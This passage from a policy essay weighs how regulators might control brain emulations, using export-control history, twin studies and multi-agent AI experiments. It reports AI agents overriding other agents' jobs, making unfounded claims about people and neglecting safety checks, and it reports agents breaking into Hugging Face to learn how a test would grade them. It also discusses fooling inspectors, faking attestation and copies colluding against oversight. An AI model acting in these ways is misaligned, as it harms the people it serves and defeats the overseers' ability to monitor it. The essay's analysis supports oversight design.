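In May 2025, lawmakers introduced a bill to make location checks on chips compulsory. It would allow inspections, company declarations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The US chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors said Nvidia's engineers had privately told him they could meet them. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges (Bloomberg Government,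 *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 8 December 2026, chip-tracking requirements appeared in the text of the annual defence bill, which the House had yet to vote on (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Although both parties agreed on the problem, 19 months had passed without a law.

American policy on which chips to sell has also changed direction repeatedly. Officials restricted the H20, a weaker chip, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In January 2026 they stopped presuming they would refuse licences for some advanced chips and began deciding case by case, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. The defence bill would now ban exports of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Nvidia had lobbied against a similar measure in 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *US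 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By December 2026 its chief executive was acknowledging to senators that smuggling happens.

Renting has been an even larger gap than smuggling, because the rules applied to the chips and not to their users. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that Chinese customers could generally rent banned chips legally in other countries. The Commerce Department has since issued rules on remote access, and the defence bill would require licences for it. Anyone who wanted to run an upload secretly would probably think of renting first, so a regulator that controlled who owns computers would also need to control who uses them.

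### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. European countries began signing a treaty against human reproductive cloning in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against all human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34. The US Congress never agreed on a federal ban.

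Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. A religious sect announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Animal cloning has continued. Companies clone pet dogs for around $50,000, and in 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned monkeys.

The bans on human cloning may have been easy to maintain. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the losses and deformities common in cloned animals would horrify most doctors and parents. Cloning a person also offers little benefit, since the clone starts as a baby, takes 20 years to grow up and has none of the original's memories. Cloning is good evidence that professional norms can hold for decades when few people want what they forbid.

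People have somewhat stronger reasons to edit an embryo's genes, and one scientist broke the norm against it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no criminal penalty, and a court later found that the team had forged its ethical approval. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan but not reported it publicly, and the authorities acted only after the twins were born.

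The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan in December 2019. A change to China's criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting an edited or cloned embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison. A Russian biologist who had said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos did not go ahead after the health ministry called it premature. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo, but the norm against such births is under more pressure than it was. In 2025 an American start-up raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

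### What separates the controls that held

| Case | Suppliers | What inspectors could see | Private gain from a breach | Agreement among states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Firms in 35 other countries by 1999 | Boxed products, not downloads | Moderate | Weak | US largely gave up in January 2000 |
| Music copying | Anyone with a copy | Central servers and some users | Small for each person | Broad on paper | Copy protection mostly gone from downloads by 2009 |
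| Published AI weights | Anyone with a copy | Almost nothing after a download | Large for some firms | None | A billion Llama downloads by March 2025 |
| Nuclear material | A few states and plants | Buildings, dust, missing material | Small for individuals, large for some states | Strong | Nine nuclear states in 2025 |
| AI chips | One main designer and one main manufacturer | Large deliveries, though replicas may fool them | Large, with resale at up to double the price | Partial, with China opposed | About 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |
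| Human cloning | Few skilled teams | Births and publications | Small | Broad | No confirmed birth |
| Gene-edited babies | Many fertility clinics | Little before a birth | Small to moderate | Broad, with gaps in the law | Three children, none confirmed since |

Whether a buyer can become a supplier matters more than the number of suppliers. The first Llama models came from one company, as most AI chips do, but anyone who has a model's weights can pass on copies, whereas getting hold of a chip doesn't let someone make more. In every case here, controls on copyable information failed once the information was out. The cases differed mainly in how long governments or companies kept trying to control it.

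Nuclear material and AI chips both come from very few sources, but controls have worked far better on nuclear material. One reason is that the lawful trade in chips is much larger. A country has a handful of enrichment plants or none, so a new one attracts attention, while Nvidia ships millions of chips to thousands of customers and a diverted server looks like all the others. Another reason is that nuclear states on both sides of the Cold War wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas China does not share the American aim of restricting chips. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips inside China isn't illegal, so smugglers run a legal risk only outside the country.

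How many people cheat seems to depend largely on what they gain by it. Tens of millions of people copied music because it was easy and cost them almost nothing. The chip trade attracted dozens of dealers and some very large alleged frauds. There was little to gain from cloning, and the honesty of doctors was enough to uphold the restrictions. This supports the hope that most people would obey reasonable rules about uploads, but in Hanson's example an illegal worker costs a hundredth as much as a legal one, and that gap is far larger than a smuggler's profit on a chip.

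The cases also suggest that governments are more likely to relax restrictions that reduce domestic companies' sales. The US government gave way on encryption when American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and it has wavered over chips partly for the same reason. It has been much steadier about nuclear weapons, which no large American industry wants to sell abroad. Firms that own uploads would be more like chip makers than nuclear plants, which is a reason to pass rules before these firms become rich, as the Collingridge dilemma would suggest.

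### Applying the record to emulation

Scan files, saved states and emulation software are like encryption, music and AI weights. A regulator could use security rules to delay the first leak, and the size of the files would help for some years, but none of these cases suggests that it could recover leaked copies. Of the five places to apply a rule, the regulator would be left mainly with the computers and the scanners. Rules on sales of work could also serve as a check on firms that trade openly.

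Like cloning, scanning would need a specialised clinic, a trained team and a willing patient, and a destructive scan would also leave a body and a death to explain. But demand for scanning would be much stronger, because a dying person who hopes to survive as an upload has more to gain than anyone has from a clone. Patients could travel to a country that allowed scanning, as some already do for assisted suicide.

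The more serious difference is that a single breach could do more harm with emulation. He Jiankui's experiment led to three children, and the norm could recover because children cannot be copied, whereas one illegal scan could start a lineage of millions. A clinic rule that failed only once in twenty years would be a great success in medicine, but for emulation that one failure might be a disaster, depending on who was scanned. Licensing clinics would still help protect patients and keep most lineages on record.

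Regulators would therefore have to rely mostly on controlling computers. Computers are a very good control point at first, because a typical early upload would need about 20,000 H100s, all in one place and closely linked. The chips alone would draw 14 megawatts, about as much as a small town, so an illegal upload of this size would be nearly as conspicuous as an enrichment plant. All 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could run only about 33 such uploads, and in practice fewer, because most buyers have nowhere near 20,000 in one place.

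### How the hardware control would weaken

The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb does not shrink, so the agency's inspectors have used the same thresholds of 8 and 25 kilograms since the 1970s. The number of chips needed for an upload would fall as chips and software improved. If it started at 20,000 and halved every two years, it would fall tenfold about every six and a half years. The table compares this number with actual trade in smuggled chips. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each chip independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the operation.

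| Chips per upload | Years from the start | Comparable deal in Epoch AI's evidence | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | Only the two largest alleged diversions were bigger | Practically none |
| 2,000 | About 7 | One order that a vendor described in 2024 | 14% |
| 200 | About 13 | An ordinary order by a company | 82% |
| 20 | About 20 | A small dealer's sales in a month | 98% |

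Chips travel in batches, so their risks of being caught are not independent. If smugglers can fool an inspector with replicas, a large operation is safer than the table suggests, and if one arrest exposes a whole network, a small operation is less safe. Still, it is hard to dispute that smuggling enough chips gets easier over time. At the start an outlaw needs one of the largest smuggling operations ever alleged, but after 13 years he needs only twenty chips, an order that dealers in China already fill routinely. Twenty chips would use about 14 kilowatts, no more than a few kitchen ovens. A hundredfold gain in software soon after the first upload would immediately cut the number he needs to 200.

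A regulator could respond by inspecting smaller computers. That would work for a while, but the number of sites would rise quickly as inspections spread from the world's largest data centres to ordinary company machine rooms, which would cost more and intrude on many more people. Building checks into chips before anyone needs them is cheaper. Location checks would not be enough, because a regulator of uploads has to know what a chip is running as well as where it is. To know what it is running, the regulator would need attestation.

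Such checks have to come early because old chips keep working. Most chips already sold lack the features needed to report their location, and nobody is likely to recall them. If chips last about six years and every new one had a built-in check from the day of the first upload, most of the unchecked stock would be gone by the time an upload needed 2,000 chips. If governments waited until uploads were cheap, outlaws could run them on unchecked second-hand chips. The slow progress of the American bill makes the second outcome plausible.

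### How far the comparison can be trusted

These seven cases were chosen by hand, and a different selection could support different conclusions. Adding illegal drugs would have made controls on physical goods look much worse, because the cocaine trade thrives even though almost every country bans it. Adding banknotes would have made controls on copyable information look better, because many colour copiers detect a pattern printed on the notes and block copying. Banknotes also support relying on hardware controls, since a few manufacturers built that check into the machines. The four explanations also tend to apply to the same cases. Nuclear material has few suppliers, visible plants and strong agreement among states, and nobody can tell from one case which of these mattered most.

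Both the successes and the failures of a restriction can go unrecorded. If a scientist decided in 1998 never to attempt human cloning because of a rule, no record of that decision exists. A child cloned secretly around that time would now look like any other young adult. Epoch AI similarly assumes that three-quarters of chip smuggling may go unnoticed.

The largest difference is that an upload could resist its own restrictions or help enforce them, which none of these technologies could do, except perhaps the newest AI models. Chip smugglers needed people to find buyers, forge papers and set up replica servers, and any of those people could make a mistake or talk to the police. An upload could do much of that work itself and persuade or pay humans to do the rest. It could also report its owner. A regulator's prospects would therefore depend partly on whom the uploads were loyal to, and above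 all on whether copies of one person would stay loyal to each other.

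## Whether copies would act as one: theory and experiments

Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson disagree mainly about loyalty, meaning whether copies of one person would keep wanting the same things. Experiments with twins and AI agents also bear on coordination, meaning whether individuals who want the same thing manage to achieve it together. A regulator needs to know about both. Loyal copies won't inform on each other, but they may make conspicuous mistakes if they are badly organised. If their loyalties are divided, one of them may inform on the others even when the group is well organised.

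### Copying workers at their best

Shulman starts from how uneven human work is. People get tired or bored, lose their thread when someone interrupts them, and do nothing useful while asleep. An operator who kept restarting an upload from her freshest snapshot would pay only for computing time spent at her peak. If her output over all the hours she would otherwise run averages 40% of that peak, the gain is

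1 / 0.4 = 2.5

The same computers would produce 2.5 times as much work. Shulman expects a gain of roughly this size for tasks that take less than about an hour.

The gain is smaller if each copy first has to find out what the task is. If the peak lasts an hour and reading the instructions takes 15 minutes, the operator loses a quarter of every copy's life, and the gain falls to about 1.9. For longer jobs, Shulman would let one copy learn what it needs and then take a new snapshot. But much of what workers learn goes out of date. Commenting on the economist Bryan Caplan's 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, Hanson pointed out that many workers keep learning about their customers, tools and suppliers. A copy restarted from a month-old snapshot lacks anything learned about customers since then, so restarting from snapshots suits proofreading better than sales.

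The blog post *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) adds that copies could be used in research. An operator could assure some copies that an uncertain claim is true and others that it is false, so that each group thinks through one possibility without being distracted by doubt. They could also test teaching methods on copies of the same student, so that differences between students don't obscure the results as they do in ordinary trials.

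### Who would accept deletion

These methods create and delete enormous numbers of short-lived copies, and they are much less effective if the copies try to escape. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, though perhaps for different reasons.

Some people might accept deletion because they expect to survive it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is the continuation of one's memories and character, not strict identity. On that view, if another copy carries on, deleting one made last night is like forgetting one evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. He concedes that the question was about a successor, not a sibling copy who lives on after one's own deletion.

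Others might see deletion as death and accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do. Even a person who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them loyal. If A is about to become B and C, and cares about them equally, she will probably get more of what she wants if B and C also care about each other equally.

A survey of philosophers is poor evidence of how a copy with ten minutes to live would behave. But an operator could test many volunteers and would need only a few willing ones, so some lineage would probably accept these terms.

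Hanson doubts that devotion is necessary, since a contract could require a copy to stop when it can no longer pay for its computer. He notes in *Shulman On Superorgs* that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them. He accepts that such contracts would favour people who take hard terms peacefully, but thinks they require far less selection than devotion to a superorganism would.

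He is probably right about ordinary work. A self-interested copy who has agreed to a one-hour life produces the same 2.5-fold gain as a devoted one, and the operator can switch her off if she changes her mind. Shared values matter more when a copy, such as a soldier or a keeper of passwords, could do great damage before anyone switched her off.

If contracts and an off switch hold an aggregate together, its members may cooperate with a regulator who takes over the switch and offers them a longer life, but members who share the aggregate's aims would refuse.

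Caplan suggests obedience to an employer as a third source of unity. He expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" people, modest workaholics who are happy to serve. He also notes that owners could motivate uploads with pain or the threat of death, since uploads could not quit. Copies who work out of fear, however, would have the strongest reason to inform on their owner.

### Testing one mind and trusting its copies

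Every copy made from a saved state starts with the same motives, so Shulman argues that an operator could test a few copies exhaustively and trust the rest. No army has been able to vet all its recruits by testing only a few.

This check cannot rule out betrayal. Even if 1,000 test copies all resist a bribe, the true rate of betrayal could still be as high as about 0.3%. If copies decided independently at that rate, there would be a 95% chance of at least one traitor among 1,000 working copies. But copies who face exactly the same situation would tend to all stay loyal or all defect, so a temptation that the tests missed could turn the whole aggregate at once.

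Hanson objects that making minds more loyal may make them worse in other ways, perhaps less mentally agile, because genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted human minds to loyal teams over a long time. This is plausible for altered minds, but the objection is weaker if an operator only selects unusually loyal people and leaves their minds unaltered.

### Restarting before copies drift apart

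To prevent divergence, Shulman proposes that each copy consent to deletion after a limited time, before its values have shifted, and that a fresh copy of the same saved state replace it.

Hanson's best objection is that this remedy throws away what the copies have learned. Suppose one copy of an engineer spends two years studying tax law and another spends them studying pumps. The operator may have no way to merge them into one mind with both sets of expertise. It could go back to the original engineer and lose both skills, or train one generalist, who would probably be worse at each subject than the copy that specialized in it.

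Shulman could answer that the operator should save each specialist after training and restart them separately. That keeps the skills, along with any change in values that came with them. With 50 trades, the operator has 50 saved states to test instead of one, each from a mind that has lived for years apart from the others. Restarting stops further drift within each trade but doesn't undo the differences in values that have already developed between trades.

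Shulman compares superorganisms to multicellular life and insect colonies, and the human body is an encouraging example. Skin and liver cells specialise without ever merging again, yet they nearly always serve the body. This is because only egg and sperm cells pass genes to the next generation, so a liver cell that multiplies at the body's expense gains no lasting descendants. An operator who controlled which saved states to copy would have similar power over specialised uploads. Unlike cells, however, uploads would have opinions about the goals they serve. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate a large mind's values from the rest of it, and an engineer who has spent two years working with tax lawyers may well have changed her mind about what the company should do.

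Drift is therefore a serious problem for research, management or diplomacy, where the work changes people. It would hardly affect copies who each work for an hour on a self-contained task.

### Competition, war and world government

Shulman expects superorganisms to win in an unregulated market, because competition would push upload wages down to the cost of computing. If a devoted lineage gets 2.5 times as much work from each computer, competition could cut the price of that work to 40% of its old level. An ordinary upload would then earn only 40% of her running costs. Even a 10% advantage would leave her about 9% short of covering them.

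This calculation is sound, but it favours whoever has the advantage, and on Hanson's account copies under contract could have most of that advantage too. Shulman's argument about inventions is stronger. A firm that spends heavily to train a better worker loses its profit if the worker's copies spread freely, and the incentive to pirate such a worker would be enormous. A lineage with stable shared values could limit its own copying without needing a court to enforce a patent.

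In Shulman's example, either of two powers could destroy the other in a surprise attack but could not prevent retaliation that would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Self-concerned people would hold back because each would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss much like ordinary deletion.

Replacing the losses would take just over three doublings. That would be about 13 weeks if hardware doubled every four weeks, but more than three years if it doubled once a year. The example also assumes that the saved states and enough factories would survive, although an enemy would surely target both. Even with these limits, the example is worrying because deterrence depends on fear of death, which some uploads might not have.

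Shulman concludes from the effects of competition and war that superorganisms would come to predominate unless a singleton controlled the process. He also thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. In his view, this raises the danger of a world government with terrible values but lowers the danger that rivals would keep altering uploads to increase output until nothing human was left. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the earliest uploads very carefully.

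Hanson thinks this conclusion goes much too far. Values are well integrated within one brain, less so in a family, and still less in a species. Integration also declines from a team to a firm to a nation. He argues that Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations of uploads would be somewhat larger than today's. No past organisation consisted of copies, so we can't settle the matter from history. But Hanson's explanation applies to copies too, because the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions and their values change with their work.

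He later conceded that workers who do the same range of tasks might all be copies of one intensively trained upload, and that these copies would find it easier to agree with each other. Both men therefore expect some extra unity among copies with the same training, but they still disagree about whether it would extend to an entire economy.

### One brilliant person copied many times

Some forum writers think a lineage could overcome the problem of specialisation if its founder were clever enough. Their usual example is John von Neumann, a mathematician who also contributed greatly to physics, economics and computing. *The economic costs of running a single John von Neumann* describes hypothetical copies of him who want to build a chemical factory. One spends a few months studying chemical engineering, others study accounting and automation, and then they plan the factory together. But the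 writer adds that one mind that studied all these subjects in turn would probably do better than the team, which suggests that even copies work less well when their knowledge is split between minds.

Sceptics reply that von Neumann would not have been the best at every job, so his copies would still gain from trading with other people. They sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest. This works less well for uploads. A brilliant lawyer hires a typist because her hours are scarce, but a lineage can make another copy to do the typing, so only its computing is scarce. Outsiders would keep a job only if they did more of it per dollar of computing than the copies did.

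Small differences in ability would therefore decide who gets copied. Sotala and Valpola note that if one worker were a tenth of a percent better than the next best, every employer in that field might prefer copies of the better one. One person is unlikely to be the best in every field, so a few hundred lineages that trade with each other seem more probable than a single self-sufficient one.

Hanson also cites history as a reason to expect that firms of uploads would limit their reliance on any one lineage. Strong family clans cooperated well internally, but they favoured relatives for jobs and dealt less fairly with outsiders, and modern economies grew partly by weakening them. A lineage that owned the firm, or the government, would not face the same pressure to limit its role.

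In the forum thread *Modest Superintelligences*, a commenter asks why large groups of educated people aren't already superhuman if numbers are enough. His nearest example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from over 100 countries helped build. He supposes that copies would cooperate better than that group did, though he thinks the group's diversity probably helped.

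Early lineages would be small because each upload would need about 20,000 H100 chips. The dozen copies planning a chemical factory would need 240,000. An upload running at five times human speed would take nearly five months to complete a two-year course of study.

### Joined minds

Hanson's objection would be much weaker if copies could pool what they had learned. Sotala and Valpola propose something similar. An emulation stores memories as changes in the strength of its synapses, so several trains of thought might share one set of synapses and all add memories to it. Sotala and Valpola also argue that joining two uploaded brains is a computer science problem, because a link between neurons in different brains need not differ from a link within one brain.

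An economist and a physicist whose minds were joined would gain extra skills, and might also notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have thought to ask about. Members of a group often do less than their share and hope that others will make up for it. Joined minds could avoid this by making sure that their private and collective aims were the same. Each could also verify the other's commitment, which people ordinarily have to take on trust.

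Joining copies into one mind would be hard. The linked brain areas would have to learn what each other's signals mean, and Sotala and Valpola expect the first links between a biological brain and an artificial extension to take months or years to become effective. The joined mind would also have to stay sane. Copies from the same scan start with matching synapses, so they should be easier to join than strangers, but the match would get worse the longer they lived apart.

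Merging minds doesn't guarantee agreement either. Sotala and Valpola describe two minds that merge to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They also warn that an enemy could deliberately build a flawed mind and send it to join a rival group. If the members share everything, the damage would spread to all of them, so a cautious aggregate might keep some members apart. Nobody has joined two human minds, and these ideas are much more speculative than Shulman's, which require only copying and deletion.

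### Twins in cooperation games

Identical twins are the closest to copies among living people. They develop from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers have compared the two kinds of twins in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

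A selfish player always gains by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who cares about the other's points will cooperate if that concern is strong enough. If each of the other's points counts for a as much as one's own, then cooperating with a cooperator is better when

3 + 3a > 5, so a > 2/3

Copies might also cooperate without caring about each other. If a player thinks her copy will make the same choice as she does with probability q, she expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7 (about 71%). Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is valid, because her choice doesn't cause her copy's choice. Those who accept it would expect cooperation to weaken as copies diverged and became harder to predict.

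Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, found that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins when they played a prisoner's dilemma with their own twin. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, studied 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore, aged seven to nine. The two kinds of twins differed in how they responded to games that rewarded either cooperating at the same moment or taking turns helping each other.

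*Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* reports a test of how often siblings agree without discussion. The sample was 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, all between seven and thirteen. The children answered questions alone, and also while trying to match their sibling's answer. Identical twins agreed significantly more often than either of the other groups. Copies would presumably be even better at guessing each other's choices, so cutting communication between them might not stop them from acting alike.

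These results support the idea that similar people cooperate more easily, but they can't show by how much. Identical twins usually spend more time together than fraternal twins, and people treat them more alike, so upbringing may explain part of the difference. The games were also short, and the children had little at stake. The most important limitation is that identical twins don't share memories, whereas two copies would both remember the same childhood and career. Copies would probably remain more alike than twins after decades apart. But they might also have more to fight over, since both would remember owning the same house and being married to the same person.

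### Teams made from one AI model

Copies of an AI language model share something closer to a whole mind, since they all run on the same trained weights. Sotala (2012) lists "perfect co-operation" among the advantages digital minds could have over people. AI developers can now test this, and so far cooperation between copies has been well short of perfect.

In GovSim, a test from 2024, several copies of one model shared a resource such as a fishing lake and had to avoid exhausting it. Most models exhausted it, and even the best sustained it in barely half the runs. Those models are now old, but researchers have found related problems in much newer ones.

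#### Shared goals, divided work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would pay for treating only 14. The agents had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

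Teams made more dangerous choices than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Greater capability therefore did not reliably make the copies act either more or less like one agent.

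Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or left it to others. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less of the gap on the news task. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of them, with authority to change any agent's work.

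These agents had the same weights and stated goals, so the results support Hanson's remark that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. Copies of a person might behave similarly, since psychologists first described diffusion of responsibility in humans. But developers train AI agents to stay within their instructions, so copies of a stubborn engineer might interfere in each other's work much more readily than these agents did.

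#### One model, different employers

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each copy a different person to serve. Across 77 scenarios, they compared teams of these copies with one agent that acted for everybody. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs, and the shared budget was too small to run every job. The table gives the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

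| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, without messages | 7% | 2% |

A smaller share of agents ever did anything in larger teams. The share fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole fall.

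Some copies worked against each other. On average, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In other scenarios, where agents arranged group meals and trips, an agent made an unfounded claim about somebody in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. An owner who hires out copies to rival clients should therefore expect them to take their clients' sides, at least to some extent.

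Simple changes removed much of the trouble. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the computing teams and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams of 4 and 8 then did better than the single agent, though teams of 16 still did not. In a hospital-clinic scenario, a few added instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. An aggregate could make similar improvements in an afternoon, so a regulator should not count on it staying disorganised.

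The agents in these experiments also weren't trying to evade anyone. In July 2026, agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test would grade them. According to the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, about a thousand agents coordinated the attack through a message board they had improvised. Agents that fail to look after patients can also still be efficient at other things. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simulated firms staffed by AI agents were more effective than single agents, though less faithful to their safety training.

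All of this evidence is limited because the AI agents, unlike uploads, started almost fresh, worked on one job and stopped. The experiments therefore resemble an hour or a day in the life of newly made copies. No experiment has followed copies of a human-like mind through years of separate work, which is when Shulman and Hanson expect their loyalties to diverge.

### How united a regulator should expect an aggregate to be

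The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of aggregate, based on both the theory and the experiments. Nobody has measured any of this in uploads.

| Kind of aggregate | Likely loyalty | How long it might last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies of one tested saved state | Very high | Indefinitely, if restarted often | A flaw that all of them share |
| Copies of one person in different trades | High at first, then uneven | Subjective months to years | Rivalry between trades or clients |
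| Uploads of different people | About as high as in a firm | As long as the pay and rules hold | Informers |
| Joined minds | High if the join works | Unknown | Sabotage and errors that spread |

An aggregate's size would affect its organisation more than its loyalty. At today's efficiency, a data centre with a million H100s could run between 25 and 100 fairly detailed uploads, a size comparable to Paliskara and colleagues' teams, which had up to 52 members. An early aggregate with a clear leader could probably act much like one person doing many tasks at once, but without a leader it might leave important work undone. An aggregate with thousands of members would need departments, and Hanson predicts that these would develop interests of their own. It could still be united enough to be dangerous, because its members could plot to seize power without agreeing about everything else.

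How long copies stay united depends on how much subjective time passes for them. Suppose, as a guess, that they can work separately for three subjective months before their values differ noticeably. The operator would then have to restart them about every 18 days at five times human speed, or every 22 hours at 100 times. Each restart would also erase what the copies had learned, unless the operator passed it on to the next copies in writing.

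Small risks also add up sooner when uploads run faster. Caplan calculates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of turning on humanity, the chance over one calendar year would be about 40%, because so many generations would pass. Similarly, if the leading copies in an aggregate have a 0.5% chance of changing sides in each subjective year, the chance over a calendar year is about 2.5% at five times human speed and 39% at 100 times. An aggregate that a regulator has inspected and approved could therefore have quite different aims a year later.

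Divided loyalties would help a regulator somewhat, since specialists who have drifted apart are more likely to report each other. But an operator planning something illegal would probably use fresh copies for the sensitive work and tell the older specialists as little as possible. A regulator that relies on informers would then hear least about the most dangerous plans.

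## What a regulator would need to know, and what it could do

A regulator that could not count on informers would have to find out for itself what an upload aggregate was doing. The table lists what the regulator would most need to know and where it could look.

| What the regulator must know | Signs visible from outside | What takes attestation or inspection of the software | Use of psychological tests |
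|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies, their location and speed | Power use, chip deliveries, quick answers | Whether there are many slow copies or a few fast ones | None |
| Descent and saved states | Almost none | Which scan each copy came from, and which snapshots exist | Slight |
| Alterations | Sudden changes in skill | A record of every edit | Needed to learn what an edit did |
| Aims | Past conduct | Which saved state is running, so that earlier tests still apply | Essential |
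| Who gives orders | Payments, contracts, who contacts whom | The content of messages | Some |
| Money and hardware | Bank records, property registers, electricity bills | What rented machines are doing | None |

A regulator's knowledge of an upload's aims goes out of date fastest. If three subjective months are enough for its values to shift, a test result for an upload running at 100 times human speed stays valid for only 22 hours. Restarting the copies from the tested state makes the old result valid again, so a regulator that can confirm which saved state is running doesn't have to keep repeating the test.

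Newly made copies of one person already know what she wants, so they may work together without exchanging instructions. An inspector who finds no instructions passing between them therefore can't conclude that they are working independently.

### Why thinking is visible but its purpose is not

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and large amounts of heat are hard to hide. If N copies run at s times human speed, and one upload at human speed draws e kilowatts, the aggregate draws roughly

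P = N × s × e

Suppose an upload needs 20 H100s to run at human speed, which draw about 14 kilowatts. The engineer's 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed would then draw 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A regulator would notice that, but couldn't tell from the power use alone what was running. 100,000 copies at human speed would draw the same amount, and so could an AI company that ran no uploads. The regulator may not know e either. If the owner secretly made the software ten times more efficient, ten times as many copies could run on the same supply.

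A power meter is even less useful for finding out what the copies are working on. The program updates the same neurons and synapses whether an upload is designing a bridge or planning a robbery, so power use hardly changes. Network traffic shows how much data leaves a building and where it goes, but encryption hides the content, and an aggregate doing research might send out very little.

Inspectors could get some idea of how fast an upload is running by asking it surprise questions. If it takes two seconds to solve a puzzle that takes people three minutes, it is probably running at about 90 times human speed. A slow answer doesn't show that the upload is running slowly, because the operator can delay the answer.

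### How attestation would work

Attestation could give a regulator some of the missing information. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software being loaded. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses the key to sign that number together with the fingerprint. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old reply. The inspector checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs.

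A regulator could approve an emulation program that counts copies, enforces a maximum speed, and records every snapshot and alteration in a log that the operator cannot edit. Attestation would prove that this program was running, which would give the regulator a reason to believe the log. It would rely on a fingerprint of the program, which stays the same, because an upload's stored state changes with every experience and a fingerprint of it would be useless within a second.

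It would not prove that the owner had no other machines. To prove that, the regulator would have to account for every chip capable of running uploads, as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. If 1% of 10 million such chips were missing, the missing chips could run 5,000 uploads at 20 chips each.

Owners also have the chips and can tamper with them. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University recovered attestation keys from current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With a stolen key, an owner could fake a report that a machine was running the approved program. Seals, cameras and unannounced visits would make tampering harder, and attestation works poorly without such physical inspection.

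### How many human inspectors it would take

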